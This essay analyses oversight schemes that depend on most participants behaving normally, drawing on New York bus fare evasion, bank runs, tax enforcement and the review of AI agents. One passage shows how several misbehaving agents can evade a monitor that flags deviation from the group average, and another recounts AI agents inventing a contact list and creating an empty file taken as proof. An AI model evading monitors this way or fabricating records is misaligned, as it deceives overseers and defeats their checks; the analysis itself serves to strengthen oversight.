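# Oversight that works only while most participants behave normally

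## How oversight comes to depend on other participants

A New York City bus ride costs $3, and paying is mostly left to the rider. Drivers are told not to confront anyone who walks past the farebox. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, relies for enforcement on a small team of unarmed inspectors who can write a summons with a fine of up to $100. An expert panel on fare evasion counted about 150 of these inspectors and about 700,000 riders who did not pay on an average weekday (MTA, 2023). A team of 150 makes sense in a city where nearly everyone pays, but it can do very little about 700,000 people who don't. *Who is enforcing the MTA’s $3 bus fare?* (Guse and Khalifeh, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the team had grown to 350 and roughly half of all bus riders were not paying. By then the MTA had suspended the whole team, after videos of two violent confrontations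 with riders came out.

Oversight is any arrangement for checking that people, companies or machines do what they should, and for acting when they don't. Much of it works only while most of those it covers behave normally, just as a bank can repay any depositor who asks but not all of them on the same day. Several of the arrangements that companies and governments now use to keep artificial intelligence safe also depend on most participants behaving normally. Evaluating each one involves asking which assumptions about the other participants it depends on, how many of them can drop out before it fails, and whether one dropping out leads others to do the same.

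### Capacity, reciprocity and reference

The most familiar form of dependence comes from overseers' limited follow-up capacity, which is the number of suspected violations they can investigate and act on in a given period. The bus inspectors' capacity is low, partly because the law requires them to see the evasion themselves before they write a summons.

Human review of AI agents has the same limit. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Organisations that use agents often have staff approve the riskier actions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for the failure that occurs when agents produce more actions than staff can examine. Reviewers start to trust the output, tire of repeated requests and end up approving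 by reflex. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly goes wrong. They suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper on large networks of agents, warns that agents may interact far too often for human overseers to follow. It proposes automated monitoring, possibly with weaker AI systems watching stronger ones.

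Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, includes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Software can read far more logs than people can, but if people still have to decide what to do about each alarm, oversight is limited by how many alarms they can handle.

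Oversight can also depend on reciprocity, where complying is worthwhile only if others comply, however many inspectors there are. "I feel like a chump for paying the fare when other riders don't," one New Yorker told the MTA. Among AI companies, the clearest example is the competitor-contingent commitment, a promise that a company will keep only if its rivals do the same. Anthropic has adopted several, arguing that if one careful developer stopped to add safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful would end up leading the field.

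The third form, dependence on reference, arises when overseers have no independent standard and infer what is normal from the participants' own conduct or reports. The MTA avoids this on its buses by counting passengers with sensors above the doors and payments with the fareboxes. If 50 passengers board and 35 pay, the evasion rate is 30%. By contrast, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes AI regulators' oversight as mainly retrospective and reliant on information and analysis from the organisation they regulate. Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, are an example. The company aims to have outside experts review them, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI, notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

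A monitor that compares each agent with the group's average can fail when several agents misbehave at once. Suppose it watches twenty agents and raises an alarm about any agent whose activity is more than twice the average. Normal activity is 1 unit and a misbehaving agent's is 3. If one agent misbehaves, the average is 1.1 and the threshold is 2.2, so the monitor catches that agent. If five misbehave, the average is 1.5 and the threshold is 3, so the monitor catches none of them. The five agents have raised the threshold to their own level of activity without switching the alarm off or hiding anything from it.

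Something similar can happen to a group's shared records. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. One anecdote cannot show how common such episodes are, but this one shows that they can happen even when the models come from different companies.

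### Defection, breaking points and strategic complementarity

A participant defects when it stops doing what the arrangement assumes it will do, with or without bad intent. For *Mamdani hasn't made NYC's buses free. Riders stopped paying anyway*, Nessen (2026) interviewed Brenda Charles, a bus rider who has a fare card and normally pays but says she can't afford to every time. She defects on the days she doesn't pay. An agent that invents a contact list by mistake also defects.

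The breaking point is the number or share of defectors beyond which the arrangement no longer works. In the alarm example, it lies between four agents and five. For the buses, it depends on the purpose of the fines. If they are meant to make evasion cost more than paying the fare, the MTA's 2023 figures allow a rough estimate. The fare was then $2.75 and the highest fine was $100, so a rider who thought only about money would save on average by evading whenever the chance of a summons was below 2.75%.

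Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 150 inspectors could write 20 summonses a day, or 3,000 in all, and that every evader ran the same risk. With 50,000 evaders, the chance of a summons would be 6%, and paying the fare would be cheaper than evading it. Above about 109,000 evaders (3,000 divided by 0.0275), evading would be cheaper. With 700,000, the chance would be about 0.4% and the expected fine 43 cents. To restore the deterrent, the inspectors would then have to write 19,250 summonses every weekday, or 128 each. In practice, the inspectors worked almost entirely on about 20 priority routes, so the risk on ordinary local buses was close to zero.

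In this calculation, every additional evader makes evasion safer for all the others. Economists call this strategic complementarity, which means that an action becomes more advantageous as more people take it. It can arise from any of the three kinds of dependence, because defectors can use up the overseers' time, make compliance less advantageous for those who still comply, or change the standard of comparison so that later defectors stand out less. This can lead to a cascade, in which each defection makes the next more likely.

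If most of the people who check a shared piece of software lose interest, the remaining people's checks may instead become more valuable, and some of them may work harder. Oversight of this kind tends to stabilize after a few defections, so whether defections lead others to check less or more has to be established case by case.

Few people work out the odds before they board a bus, and most New York riders were still paying in 2023. The MTA's panel thought the example set by other riders mattered more. It concluded that evasion "can actually breed more evasion", because people who see others get away with something are more inclined to try it. It based this on general findings from psychology and on remarks such as one from a rider whose father had told him not to pay because nobody else did. This evidence makes the effect plausible for buses but doesn't measure its size.

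### Independent and correlated defection

Defections are independent when one participant's defection doesn't help predict whether the others will defect. They are correlated when many participants defect together, either because they react to one another or because something affects them all. A common shock is an event or shared trait that changes the behaviour of many participants at once.

The buses have had at least one such shock. The MTA made them free from March to August 2020, as a precaution against COVID-19, and for part of that time told riders to board at the back. By the end of 2022 fare evasion was about 37%, some 16 percentage points higher than just before the pandemic. There may have been a second shock when Zohran Mamdani won the mayoralty on a promise of free buses, which he has not been able to introduce. In June 2026 paid bus ridership was nearly 8% lower than a year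 before, and Janno Lieber, who chairs the MTA, attributes some of this to "all the talk of free bus". Nessen reports that fare income rose on the subway and commuter railroads over the same period. That fits Lieber's explanation, but it would fit equally well if bus riders were copying one another, and it is hard to tell a shock from a cascade using totals alone.

AI agents' failures can be correlated from the start. Reid and colleagues point out that when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, a single flaw is present in all of them. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that even agents with no means of communication can have correlated failures, because they share a model or an environment, or because a task is hard for all of them. Independence therefore has to be shown, and the fact that agents cannot communicate is not enough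 to show it.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a system of three agents that sort cases by urgency, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as frequent as they would be if the agents erred independently. Such measurements come from studies of particular systems, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of correlated failures among agents in actual use as still limited.

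### A system of twenty members

A numerical example shows how much correlation matters. Suppose a system has twenty members and fails if ten or more defect in the same month. Each member defects in 5% of months, so an average of one member defects each month.

Suppose first that they defect independently. The chance that ten particular members defect while the other ten do not is

0.05¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁴.

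There are 184,756 ways to pick ten members out of twenty, so the chance of exactly ten defections is 184,756 times as large, or about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Eleven or more defections add another 0.05 × 10⁻⁸, for a total of 1.13 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in ninety million. At that rate the system would fail about once every seven million years.

Now suppose that a common shock occurs in 4% of months, and that in such a month each member defects with probability 0.8. To keep the average at 5%, members must defect less often the rest of the time. If q is their rate in a month without a shock, then

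0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × q = 0.05,

which gives q = 0.01875, a little under 2%. In a shock month the expected number of defectors is sixteen, and the chance of at least ten is 99.94%. In a calm month the chance of ten or more is less than one in a trillion. The overall chance of failure is therefore

0.04 × 0.9994 + 0.96 × (almost nothing) ≈ 0.04,

or 4%. The system now fails about once every two years. Its members are exactly as reliable on average as before, and failure is some 3.5 million times more likely.

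The average rate of defection is a poor guide to the danger because it only limits how often many participants defect at once. If one participant defects per month on average, ten or more can defect in at most 10% of months, since otherwise the average would be higher. The true share could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how the defections cluster.

A record of good behaviour does not reveal whether members are vulnerable to a shared shock. With a 4% chance of a shock each month, an overseer has about a two in three chance of seeing none in ten months (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). During those months the members act independently, each defecting a little under 2% of the time, so their record looks like that of twenty members who defect at the same rate and will never face a shock. The overseer would expect to see about four defections in those ten months, compared with ten in the system that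 fails once in seven million years, so the shock-prone system would look safer. The overseer would not observe the 5% average defection rate either, because most of it comes from shock months, and none has occurred yet.

Waiting provides evidence about the risk of a shock only slowly. If the risk is 4% a month, it takes 74 months, over six years, before the chance of having seen no shock falls below 5%. If the risk is 1% a month, it takes almost 25 years. Both figures assume that the members and their surroundings stay the same throughout. Watching more members does not shorten the wait, because two hundred members observed over ten months provide two thousand observations of individual conduct but only ten months in which a shock could have come.

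## Bank runs: Silicon Valley Bank and the models behind it

Bank runs are the best-studied kind of correlated defection. A bank lends out or invests most of its customers' money, so it can't repay them all at once, and a customer who withdraws without needing the cash is defecting. Economists have worked out in detail when one such withdrawal leads to the next. Silicon Valley Bank failed this way in two days in March 2023.

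### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) is the fullest official account of its failure. Deposits grew from about $45 billion in 2017 to more than $200 billion in March 2022, and SVB put much of the new money into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities while interest rates were low. Such securities lose value when rates rise, and rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. By the end of that year, the securities that SVB planned to hold until they matured were worth $15.2 billion less than their book value. That was almost as much as SVB's equity of $15.5 billion, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.

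Most of SVB's depositors stood to lose a lot of money if the bank failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) guarantees deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, but start-ups keep far more than that in their accounts, and about 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. SVB's managers assumed that these customers would stay because they were loyal.

On 8 March 2023, SVB's parent company announced that the bank had sold nearly all its available-for-sale securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and that it planned to raise $2 billion in new capital. The same day, the owner of another bank, Silvergate, said it would wind that bank down. SVB's customers began to speculate on social media about whether their bank was solvent. On 9 March they asked to withdraw about $42 billion within eight hours, nearly 25% of the bank's $166 billion in deposits, according to the state regulator,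 California DFPI (2023).

California DFPI's *Order Taking Possession of Property and Business* (2023) records that SVB had a cash balance of about minus $958 million at the close of business on 9 March. The bank and its regulators had tried and failed to cover the gap by moving collateral from various sources. Customers had asked to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, bringing the two-day total of attempted withdrawals to about 86% of all deposits. The DFPI closed the bank on 10 March and put the FDIC in charge. The FDIC later estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

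### The Diamond–Dybvig model

Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard explanation of bank runs in 1983. In a small version of their model, 100 depositors put 1 each into a bank, which invests the money. The investments return 1.50 for every 1 if the bank holds them to the end, but only 1.00 if it has to sell early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

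A person who invested alone would get 1.00 if they needed the money early and 1.50 if they didn't. The bank offers 1.10 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left among those who wait. If only the 25 who need their money early withdraw, the bank sells investments worth 27.50. The other 72.50 grow to 108.75, or 1.45 for each of the 75 who waited. Depositors give up 0.05 if they can wait to get 0.10 more if they can't, which is a reasonable price for insurance.

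The trouble is that the 75 patient depositors can also withdraw early, and the bank can't tell who really needs the money. If n people withdraw in total, each person who waits gets

1.5 × (100 − 1.10n) / (100 − n).

| Number who withdraw early | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 1.35 |
| 72 | 1.11 |
| 73 | 1.09 |
| 80 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.15 |
| 91 or more | 0 |

Each early withdrawal uses up 1.10 of the bank's investments, though the depositor put in only 1. The depositors who stay lose the extra 0.10 and the growth on it. Once 73 people have withdrawn (the 25 who need the money and 48 patient depositors), waiting pays less than the 1.10 from withdrawing, so everyone who can still get out is better off doing so.

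If all 100 depositors run, the bank can pay 90 of them in full. The next gets the last 1.00, and the other nine get nothing. Depositors receive 1.00 each on average, compared with about 1.36 when the patient ones wait. Yet a depositor who waited while the others ran would get nothing, so no single depositor would do better by waiting.

A bank with sound investments can therefore end up in either of two stable outcomes. Patient depositors wait if they expect the others to wait, and run if they expect a run. The model can't predict which will happen. Economists often add a "sunspot", any event that everyone sees and takes as a cue to run, even if it has nothing to do with the bank. Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that this is of little use to supervisors, who can't measure or prepare for a sunspot.

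### From two outcomes to one threshold

Global games are models in which everyone has slightly different information about the same facts. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to attacks on currencies in 1998, and Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied them to bank runs in 2005. Their models replace two possible outcomes with a threshold for the bank's health, below which depositors run and above which they stay.

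In the example, suppose that nobody knows the final return and each depositor has a private estimate with a small error. If the return is below about 1.14, withdrawing is better even when only the 25 leave. Suppose also that at some very high return nobody would run, because other investors would buy the bank's investments at a good price. A depositor whose estimate is slightly above 1.14 knows that many others probably have estimates below 1.14 and will withdraw, so withdrawing is better for her too. The same then holds for someone with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. A similar chain of reasoning leads down from the very high returns, where everyone stays. When the errors are small, the two chains meet at a single point.

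A depositor whose estimate is at that point can't tell whether the others' estimates are higher or lower than hers. To her, the number of the other 74 patient depositors who will run is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 74. With a return of 1.50, waiting pays an average of 1.04 across these 75 possibilities, and withdrawing pays 1.09. The two are equal at a return of about 1.58, which is the threshold. This bank's return of 1.50 is below the threshold, so its depositors will run, although each patient depositor would have received 1.45 if they had all waited.

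The threshold depends on the deposit terms as well as the investments. If the bank paid 1.05 for an early withdrawal instead of 1.10, the threshold would fall to about 1.30 and the same bank would be safe. It would then take 86 withdrawals, instead of 73, to make waiting the worse choice.

The single threshold depends on information being mostly private. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, point out that two outcomes can become possible again when a public signal is precise enough compared with people's private ones, because everyone then knows what everyone else has seen and can use it as a cue. SVB's announcement of 8 March was a public signal of this kind.

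### Panic or bad assets

Both models allow a run to destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived. Economists disagree about how often this happens. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) separates the possible cases with a simple balance sheet. A bank with deposits of 90 and cash of 20 still owes 70 after paying out all its cash. If its loans will bring in less than 70, it is insolvent and will fail whether or not anyone runs. If its cash runs out early, a receiver takes over. Suppose this destroys a fifth of the loans' value. The bank can then repay everyone only if the loans were originally worth at least 87.5. Panic can therefore cause failure only when the loans are worth between 70 and 87.5.

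The historical record suggests that few failed banks were in that range. MIT's *The flawed fundamentals of failing banks* reports that Verner and his co-authors used language models to search old newspapers and found 3,421 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. The lecture notes *Bank Runs and Failures* summarise their data on the five years before banks failed. Profits fell and bad loans mounted over several years, and banks that failed after a run looked almost the same as banks that failed without one. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the central bank, cites the researchers' estimate that fewer than 8% of the banks that failed before deposit insurance could have been solvent banks brought down by a run. Between 1863 and 1937 the federal regulator of national banks blamed runs for less than 2% of failures.

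When depositors ran on strong banks, the banks usually survived. According to Correia and colleagues, other banks helped them, their owners put in new capital, or they publicly showed their strength or suspended withdrawals. This is good evidence that runs seldom caused strong banks to fail, but it doesn't show that the banks would have survived without those measures. The researchers also take low repayments to depositors as a sign of insolvency, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how much value the closure itself destroyed.

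The case for panic rests largely on more recent work. SVB's securities were easy to sell, so in the simple balance sheet above there would have been almost no room for a panic. But a bank like SVB also profits from paying its depositors less than the market rate, as long as they stay. The 2025 model by Drechsler, Savov, Schnabl and Wang, which the lecture notes explain, treats these future profits as an asset that a run destroys. If this asset is worth 10 in the example, a bank whose loans will bring in only 60 can survive while its depositors are calm. The range of loan values in which a run causes the failure then widens to between 60 and 87.5.

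Many banks had similar losses on their securities in 2022, but only those with very large shares of uninsured deposits came under pressure. A supplement to *Bank Runs and Failures* describes a study by Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner that found runs on 22 banks in 2023. Banks with weak finances were more likely to experience a run, as global games models predict.

Official accounts give mixed evidence about SVB's financial health. California's closure order says the bank was in "sound financial condition" before 9 March. But subtracting its $15.2 billion of losses on securities from its $15.5 billion of equity leaves only $0.3 billion. SVB was weak, and the run closed it that week. Whether it could have recovered depends on how much its cheap deposits were worth, which the official reviews don't settle.

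Blame for SVB's failure is still disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its 2023 review put some of the blame on looser rules for banks of SVB's size. In September 2026, Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the first results of an independent review (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). These blame a "culture of risk aversion" among the Fed's supervisors, not deregulation or social media, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. So far the reviewers have only reassessed three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026). California's regulator found in 2023 that social media and digital banking made the run larger and faster, which can be true even if they did not contribute to the bank's weakness.

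### Insurance, suspension and emergency lending

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run by guaranteeing what a depositor gets for waiting. If the 75 patient depositors are certain to receive at least 1.10 whatever the others do, none of them gains by withdrawing early, so they all stay and the guarantee costs nothing.

Insuring only some depositors can be enough to prevent a run. If 28 of the 75 are fully insured and don't withdraw, at most 72 people can withdraw, and waiting still pays 1.11. Insuring those 28 therefore protects the other 47 too. But insurance covered only about 6% of SVB's deposits, and 6% of the 75 would be four or five people, far too few to prevent a run.

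Deposit insurance has had a large effect in the United States. Before the FDIC existed, the median failing bank lost 14% of its deposits before it closed, according to *Bank Runs and Failures*. Since then the figure has been about 2%. But insured depositors have little reason to care how their bank is run, so a bad bank can stay open until its supervisors step in.

A bank can also suspend withdrawals after a set number. If it announces in advance that it will pay only the first 25, patient depositors know that 72.50 will stay invested and that waiting will pay them 1.45 each. Any limit from 25 to 72 removes the reason to run, and a higher limit within that range leaves more room for error about how many people need their money. If 35 people turn out to need cash, a limit of 25 leaves ten of them without it, while a limit of 50 covers them all.

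A central bank can prevent the forced sales by lending to the bank. Suppose 73 people withdraw and the bank takes an interest-free loan for the 80.30 it owes them. It keeps all its investments, which grow to 150. After repaying the loan, it has 69.70 left for the 27 who waited, or 2.58 each. Withdrawals no longer hurt those who stay, so the strategic complementarity is gone. But if the investments turn out to be bad, the central bank takes the loss. *Lender of Last Resort* (2025), a study of the 2023 failures, therefore recommends that the Fed lend to solvent banks with enough collateral.

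Lending must also arrive in time. SVB had failed its own tests of whether it could meet heavy withdrawals, and it had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis. *Lender of Last Resort* calls for the systems that transfer collateral to stay open longer. Banks also hesitate to use the Fed's emergency lending because word of it may suggest that they are in trouble, as Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* explains. News of an emergency loan could therefore start a run.

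None of the three improves a bank's bad assets. The Richmond Fed's *Bank Failures* concludes that insurance and emergency lending are not enough without adequate capital and sound risk management.

### AI systems as depositors and investors

Since 2025, several researchers have replaced the people in these models with AI systems. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2025) used a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could redeem their shares early. Redeeming early paid 1, while waiting paid up to 2, depending on the strength of the economy, which every investor could see as a number between 0 and 1. To pay out 1, the fund had to sell assets worth more than 1, and the investors who stayed bore the extra cost, which was 5% in one version and 35% in another.

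Redeeming is best whatever the others do when economic strength is below 0.50. Waiting is always best above about 0.54 when the extra cost is 5%, and above about 0.97 when it is 35%. In between, redeeming is best if enough others redeem, and otherwise waiting is best.

The researchers gave all 30 decisions to copies of one OpenAI model, either 4o-mini or o3-mini. At the 5% cost, copies of o3-mini without any memory of earlier rounds behaved almost like one investor. All of them redeemed when the economy was weaker than about 0.51, and almost none did just above that. At 35%, the tipping point rose to about 0.60 and the copies agreed less. Above that level, 40 to 50% of them still redeemed in some rounds, and withdrawals neared zero only when the economy was stronger than 0.85. With the study's numbers, the global-games formula gives thresholds of 0.51 and 0.61. The models tipped almost exactly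 where the theory predicts, even though they all saw the same number instead of slightly different ones.

Not all the AI systems behaved like this. 4o-mini's tipping point moved only about half as far when the cost rose. When its copies were briefly reminded of the previous round, their withdrawals fell off gradually instead of all at once. The researchers also tested much simpler programs that learn by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. When waiting carried a risk of getting nothing, these programs withdrew even in strong economies, where waiting paid more on average whatever the others did. Whether waiting carried this risk did not affect the language models. How alike AI investors act therefore depends on the type of system, what it remembers and how much damage others' withdrawals do.

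Rajan and Ruaño simulated the March 2023 crisis with three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic (which failed that May) and a safer regional bank. Each bank had 50 depositors, all played by OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. In every round, the depositors saw the bank's finances, the number of people who had withdrawn in the previous round, and posts from depositors they were connected to. Among the uninsured depositors, 81.3% chose to withdraw, compared with 34.5% of the insured. The simulated SVB and First Republic failed, while the regional bank lost only 6% of its deposits. When the researchers gave the model a similar problem from a laboratory experiment, its answers varied less than those of the human subjects.

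These percentages come from a single simulation, in which the researchers scripted part of SVB's decline. They also ran thousands of simulations with simple rules in place of the language model and got similar patterns. The order in which the banks failed therefore depends more on the connections and balance sheets the researchers chose than on the use of a language model. In the rule-based simulations, First Republic failed in 20% of runs when it shared some depositors with SVB but had no other connection to it. Adding social networks among depositors raised this to 65%, and letting news of SVB's distress spread to First Republic's customers raised it to 85%.

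The figure of one third for insured depositors is notable because people with full insurance have nothing to gain by running. *Bank Run, Interrupted* describes a related experiment in which simulated depositors read a viral post that spread panic about their bank. Direct, personal and strongly reassuring messages from the bank made them much less inclined to withdraw.

Speed matters as well as similarity. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a crisis occurs when the share of investors who run exceeds what the system can withstand. Suppose human investors who try to get out succeed half the time, while AI investors always succeed. If the cost of staying is 30% of what an investor earns when there is no crisis, a market of only humans is safe if it can withstand a run by 15% of investors. With half the investors replaced by AI, it must be able to withstand 22.5%, and with only AI, 30%. A market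 that can withstand 20% is therefore safe with only human investors but unsafe when half the investors are AI. Better private information doesn't change this threshold, but it means a larger share of investors joins a run when one happens.

The experiments used small models from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers explicitly described the situation to the models in a prompt. The results show that copies of a model can switch behavior together, but they don't show how today's AI agents would behave with real money.

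### Four ingredients of a run

Bank runs combine four ingredients, and other arrangements can be checked for each of them:

1. Complementarity: does each defection make defecting more attractive for those who remain? In the example, waiting pays 1.45 when 25 people withdraw and 1.09 when 73 do.
2. First-mover advantage: do the first to defect do better than the last? The first 90 in the queue get 1.10 each, and the last nine get nothing.
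3. A limited reserve: is there a stock of money, time or staff that defections use up, and how many does it take to exhaust it? SVB's cash was gone by the end of the first day.
4. A shared signal: can something lead many participants to reconsider at the same moment, knowing that the others are doing so too? SVB's customers had the announcement of 8 March.

Fare evasion on New York's buses has complementarity, a limited reserve (the inspectors' time) and perhaps a shared signal (the free travel of 2020), but riders gain no advantage by being first to evade. The risk of a fine is highest for the first person to stop paying and almost zero once thousands of others have stopped. Riders therefore have no need to hurry, which helps explain why fare evasion spread over years while SVB's customers tried to empty their accounts in two days.

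## Spot checks with few inspectors: tax audits and the review of AI agents' work

On New York's buses, the chance of a fine falls as more riders stop paying. Random checks on a fixed share of all activity don't have this weakness. If an overseer checks 20% of all transactions, each violator has a 20% chance of being checked, whether there are ten violators or a thousand. But the follow-up work still grows with the number of violators, because someone has to investigate what the checks find, hear the other side and impose a penalty. Ten violators produce about two cases and a thousand produce about 200, so a team that can handle only 50 has to drop 150 of them.

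### Two stable outcomes

Suppose overseers are responsible for 1,000 participants and can carry out 50 investigations in each period. Breaking the rules gains a participant 10, and being punished loses them 100. A participant who weighs only these amounts will comply if the chance of punishment is above 10%. Suppose the overseers learn of every violation, choose at random which ones to investigate, and punish every violator they investigate. With 200 violators, each violator's chance of punishment is 50/200, or 25%.

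The table gives the average gain or loss from breaking the rules, with 50 investigations and with half as many.

| Number of violators | Result with 50 investigations | Result with 25 investigations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −90 | −40 |
| 100 | −40 | −15 |
| 250 | −10 | 0 |
| 500 | 0 | +5 |
| 750 | +3.3 | +6.7 |
| 1,000 | +5 | +7.5 |

If everyone else complies, a lone violator is certain to be punished and ends up 90 worse off, so full compliance is stable. Universal violation is also stable, because each of the 1,000 violators has only a 5% chance of punishment and comes out 5 ahead on average. The threshold between the two outcomes is 500 violators.

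With half the staff, and so 25 investigations, the breaking point is 250 violators. If about 20 people violate in a normal period, 25 investigations still cover all of them, so the record of punishments stays the same and the cut can look harmless. But if something leads 300 people to violate at once, each would face a 17% chance of punishment with the full staff and would do better to stop. With half the staff, the chance is 8%, and others would do better to join them.

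Restoring compliance takes more staff than maintaining it. While most of the 1,000 people comply, 50 investigations per period are more than enough. Once all 1,000 people break the rules, overseers who pick cases at random need more than 100 investigations per period to make compliance worthwhile again.

Checking a larger share of activity doesn't raise a violator's chance of punishment once the checks turn up more cases than investigators can handle. If there are 600 violators and investigators can handle 50 cases, checking 20% of activity turns up 120 cases, and each violator's chance of punishment is 20% × 50/120, or 8.3%. Checking 40% turns up 240 cases, and the chance is 40% × 50/240, which is still 8.3%.

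False alarms use up capacity too. Suppose the 20% sample also produces 40 false alarms, and investigators can't recognise them without a full investigation. The breaking point then falls from 500 violators to 300. With 300 violators, the investigators have 60 real cases and 40 false ones. They investigate half of them, so each violator's chance of punishment is exactly 10%.

Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, prove a similar result for a government that can force only a small share of its taxpayers to pay. Each taxpayer can settle for a little less than the full debt, or refuse and risk being forced to pay all of it. Settling is better if everyone else settles, because a lone refuser is sure to pay in full, but refusing is better if everyone refuses, because each taxpayer's risk is then low. The economists Marco Bassetto and Christopher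 Phelan have called such mass refusal a "tax riot".

### An announced order of priority

Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, proposed a way to escape the bad outcome by concentrating the existing staff. *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications* summarises his idea of "dynamic concentration". The authorities warn potential violators and then punish a few of them swiftly and heavily. The others come to expect the same treatment, and at some point the situation tips from many violations to few.

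In the example with 1,000 participants, the overseers could rank everyone, publish the ranking and always investigate the highest-ranked violators first. The top 50 know they can't escape an investigation if they violate, whatever everyone else does, so they comply. The next 50 can work this out and see that all 50 investigations are left for them, so they comply as well. The same reasoning applies down to number 1,000. It is no longer stable for everyone to violate, and the overseers end up not having to investigate anyone.

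This takes 20 steps of reasoning, and Kapon and colleagues point out that people in laboratory experiments rarely get past two or three. Larger groups reduce the number of steps. The overseers could announce four groups of 250 and punish violators chosen at random from the highest group that has any. Even if everyone in the top group violated, each would face a 20% chance of punishment, twice the chance needed to deter them.

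The overseers can also threaten one group, wait until its members comply and then use the same investigators to threaten the next. Kapon and colleagues call this prioritized iterative enforcement. People lower on the list no longer have to predict what those above them will do.

People who can't comply limit how many taxpayers a government can credibly threaten. Suppose one in ten of 1,000 taxpayers is unable to pay, and forced collection costs the others barely more than paying voluntarily, so only a near-certain threat works. Each group of 50 then uses up five forced collections. A government that can carry out only 50 forced collections runs out after 500 taxpayers, and the other 500 have no reason to pay. The best ranking therefore starts with people who owe a lot and are likely to pay, because they bring in the most money per forced collection used.

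Police applied a related idea in Operation Ceasefire, an American programme against gang killings. They publicly promised to deal with homicides in the order they occurred, so the first gang to kill would fare worst. This reverses the incentive in a bank run, where the first depositors to leave do best.

### Field experiments on taxes and probation

The priority method works only if people respond to a credible threat. Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested this on more than 40,000 taxpayers in Denmark for *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to a random selection of employees before they filed their returns. It told some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited. A control group received no letter.

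Both the audits and the letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither affected income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax authority, on which there was almost no evasion to begin with. A computer can compare every tax return with those reports, so these checks still cover every return when more people try to cheat.

The letters' threats worked on a sample of taxpayers, but an authority with limited staff couldn't truthfully promise every taxpayer a 50% chance of an audit. Kapon and colleagues raise this objection to experiments that greatly increase costly enforcement, and they designed their own field experiment to avoid it.

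From April to September 2021, researchers worked with Jesús María, a fairly affluent district of Lima, to collect overdue property taxes from 13,432 people. The district's last resort was to garnish a debtor's bank account, which it could do about 400 times a month. The researchers randomly split the debtors into two groups and allowed the same maximum number of garnishments for each.

In the control group, the district followed its usual practice. It notified all debtors at once, sent most of them legal writs, waited a quarter and then garnished accounts, mostly those of people with large debts, without announcing in what order it would do so. In the other group, it ranked the debtors every week. It gave the top 400 a deadline, on average six weeks away, after which it would garnish their accounts. It told the next 400 that it would garnish theirs within 12 weeks, and everyone else only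 that they might move up the list. As people paid, others took their places.

The district carried out 533 garnishments under the priority system and 531 in the control group. Under the priority system, it collected 9.2% more tax, or 7.5% more after a correction for a few very large payments, and sent a third as many notices and writs.

People took time to pay, which complicated the design. In one of the researchers' examples, a city can garnish 20 accounts every ten days over a period of 50 days. If it threatens 20 people at a time and all of them pay, it collects from 100 people. If it threatens 50 at a time and only 60% pay, it collects from 150 and can still garnish all 20 who refuse in each round. In Jesús María, the researchers therefore issued about twice as many direct threats as the district could have carried out, and the district needed to carry out only half as many as it could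 have.

Not all the results fit the theory. Legal writs, which the district enforced only weakly, increased payments about as much as being placed in the top group did. People evidently responded to official letters without working out the odds. Debtors who learned that they were in the lowest group paid slightly less than they otherwise would have, which is a drawback of publishing an order.

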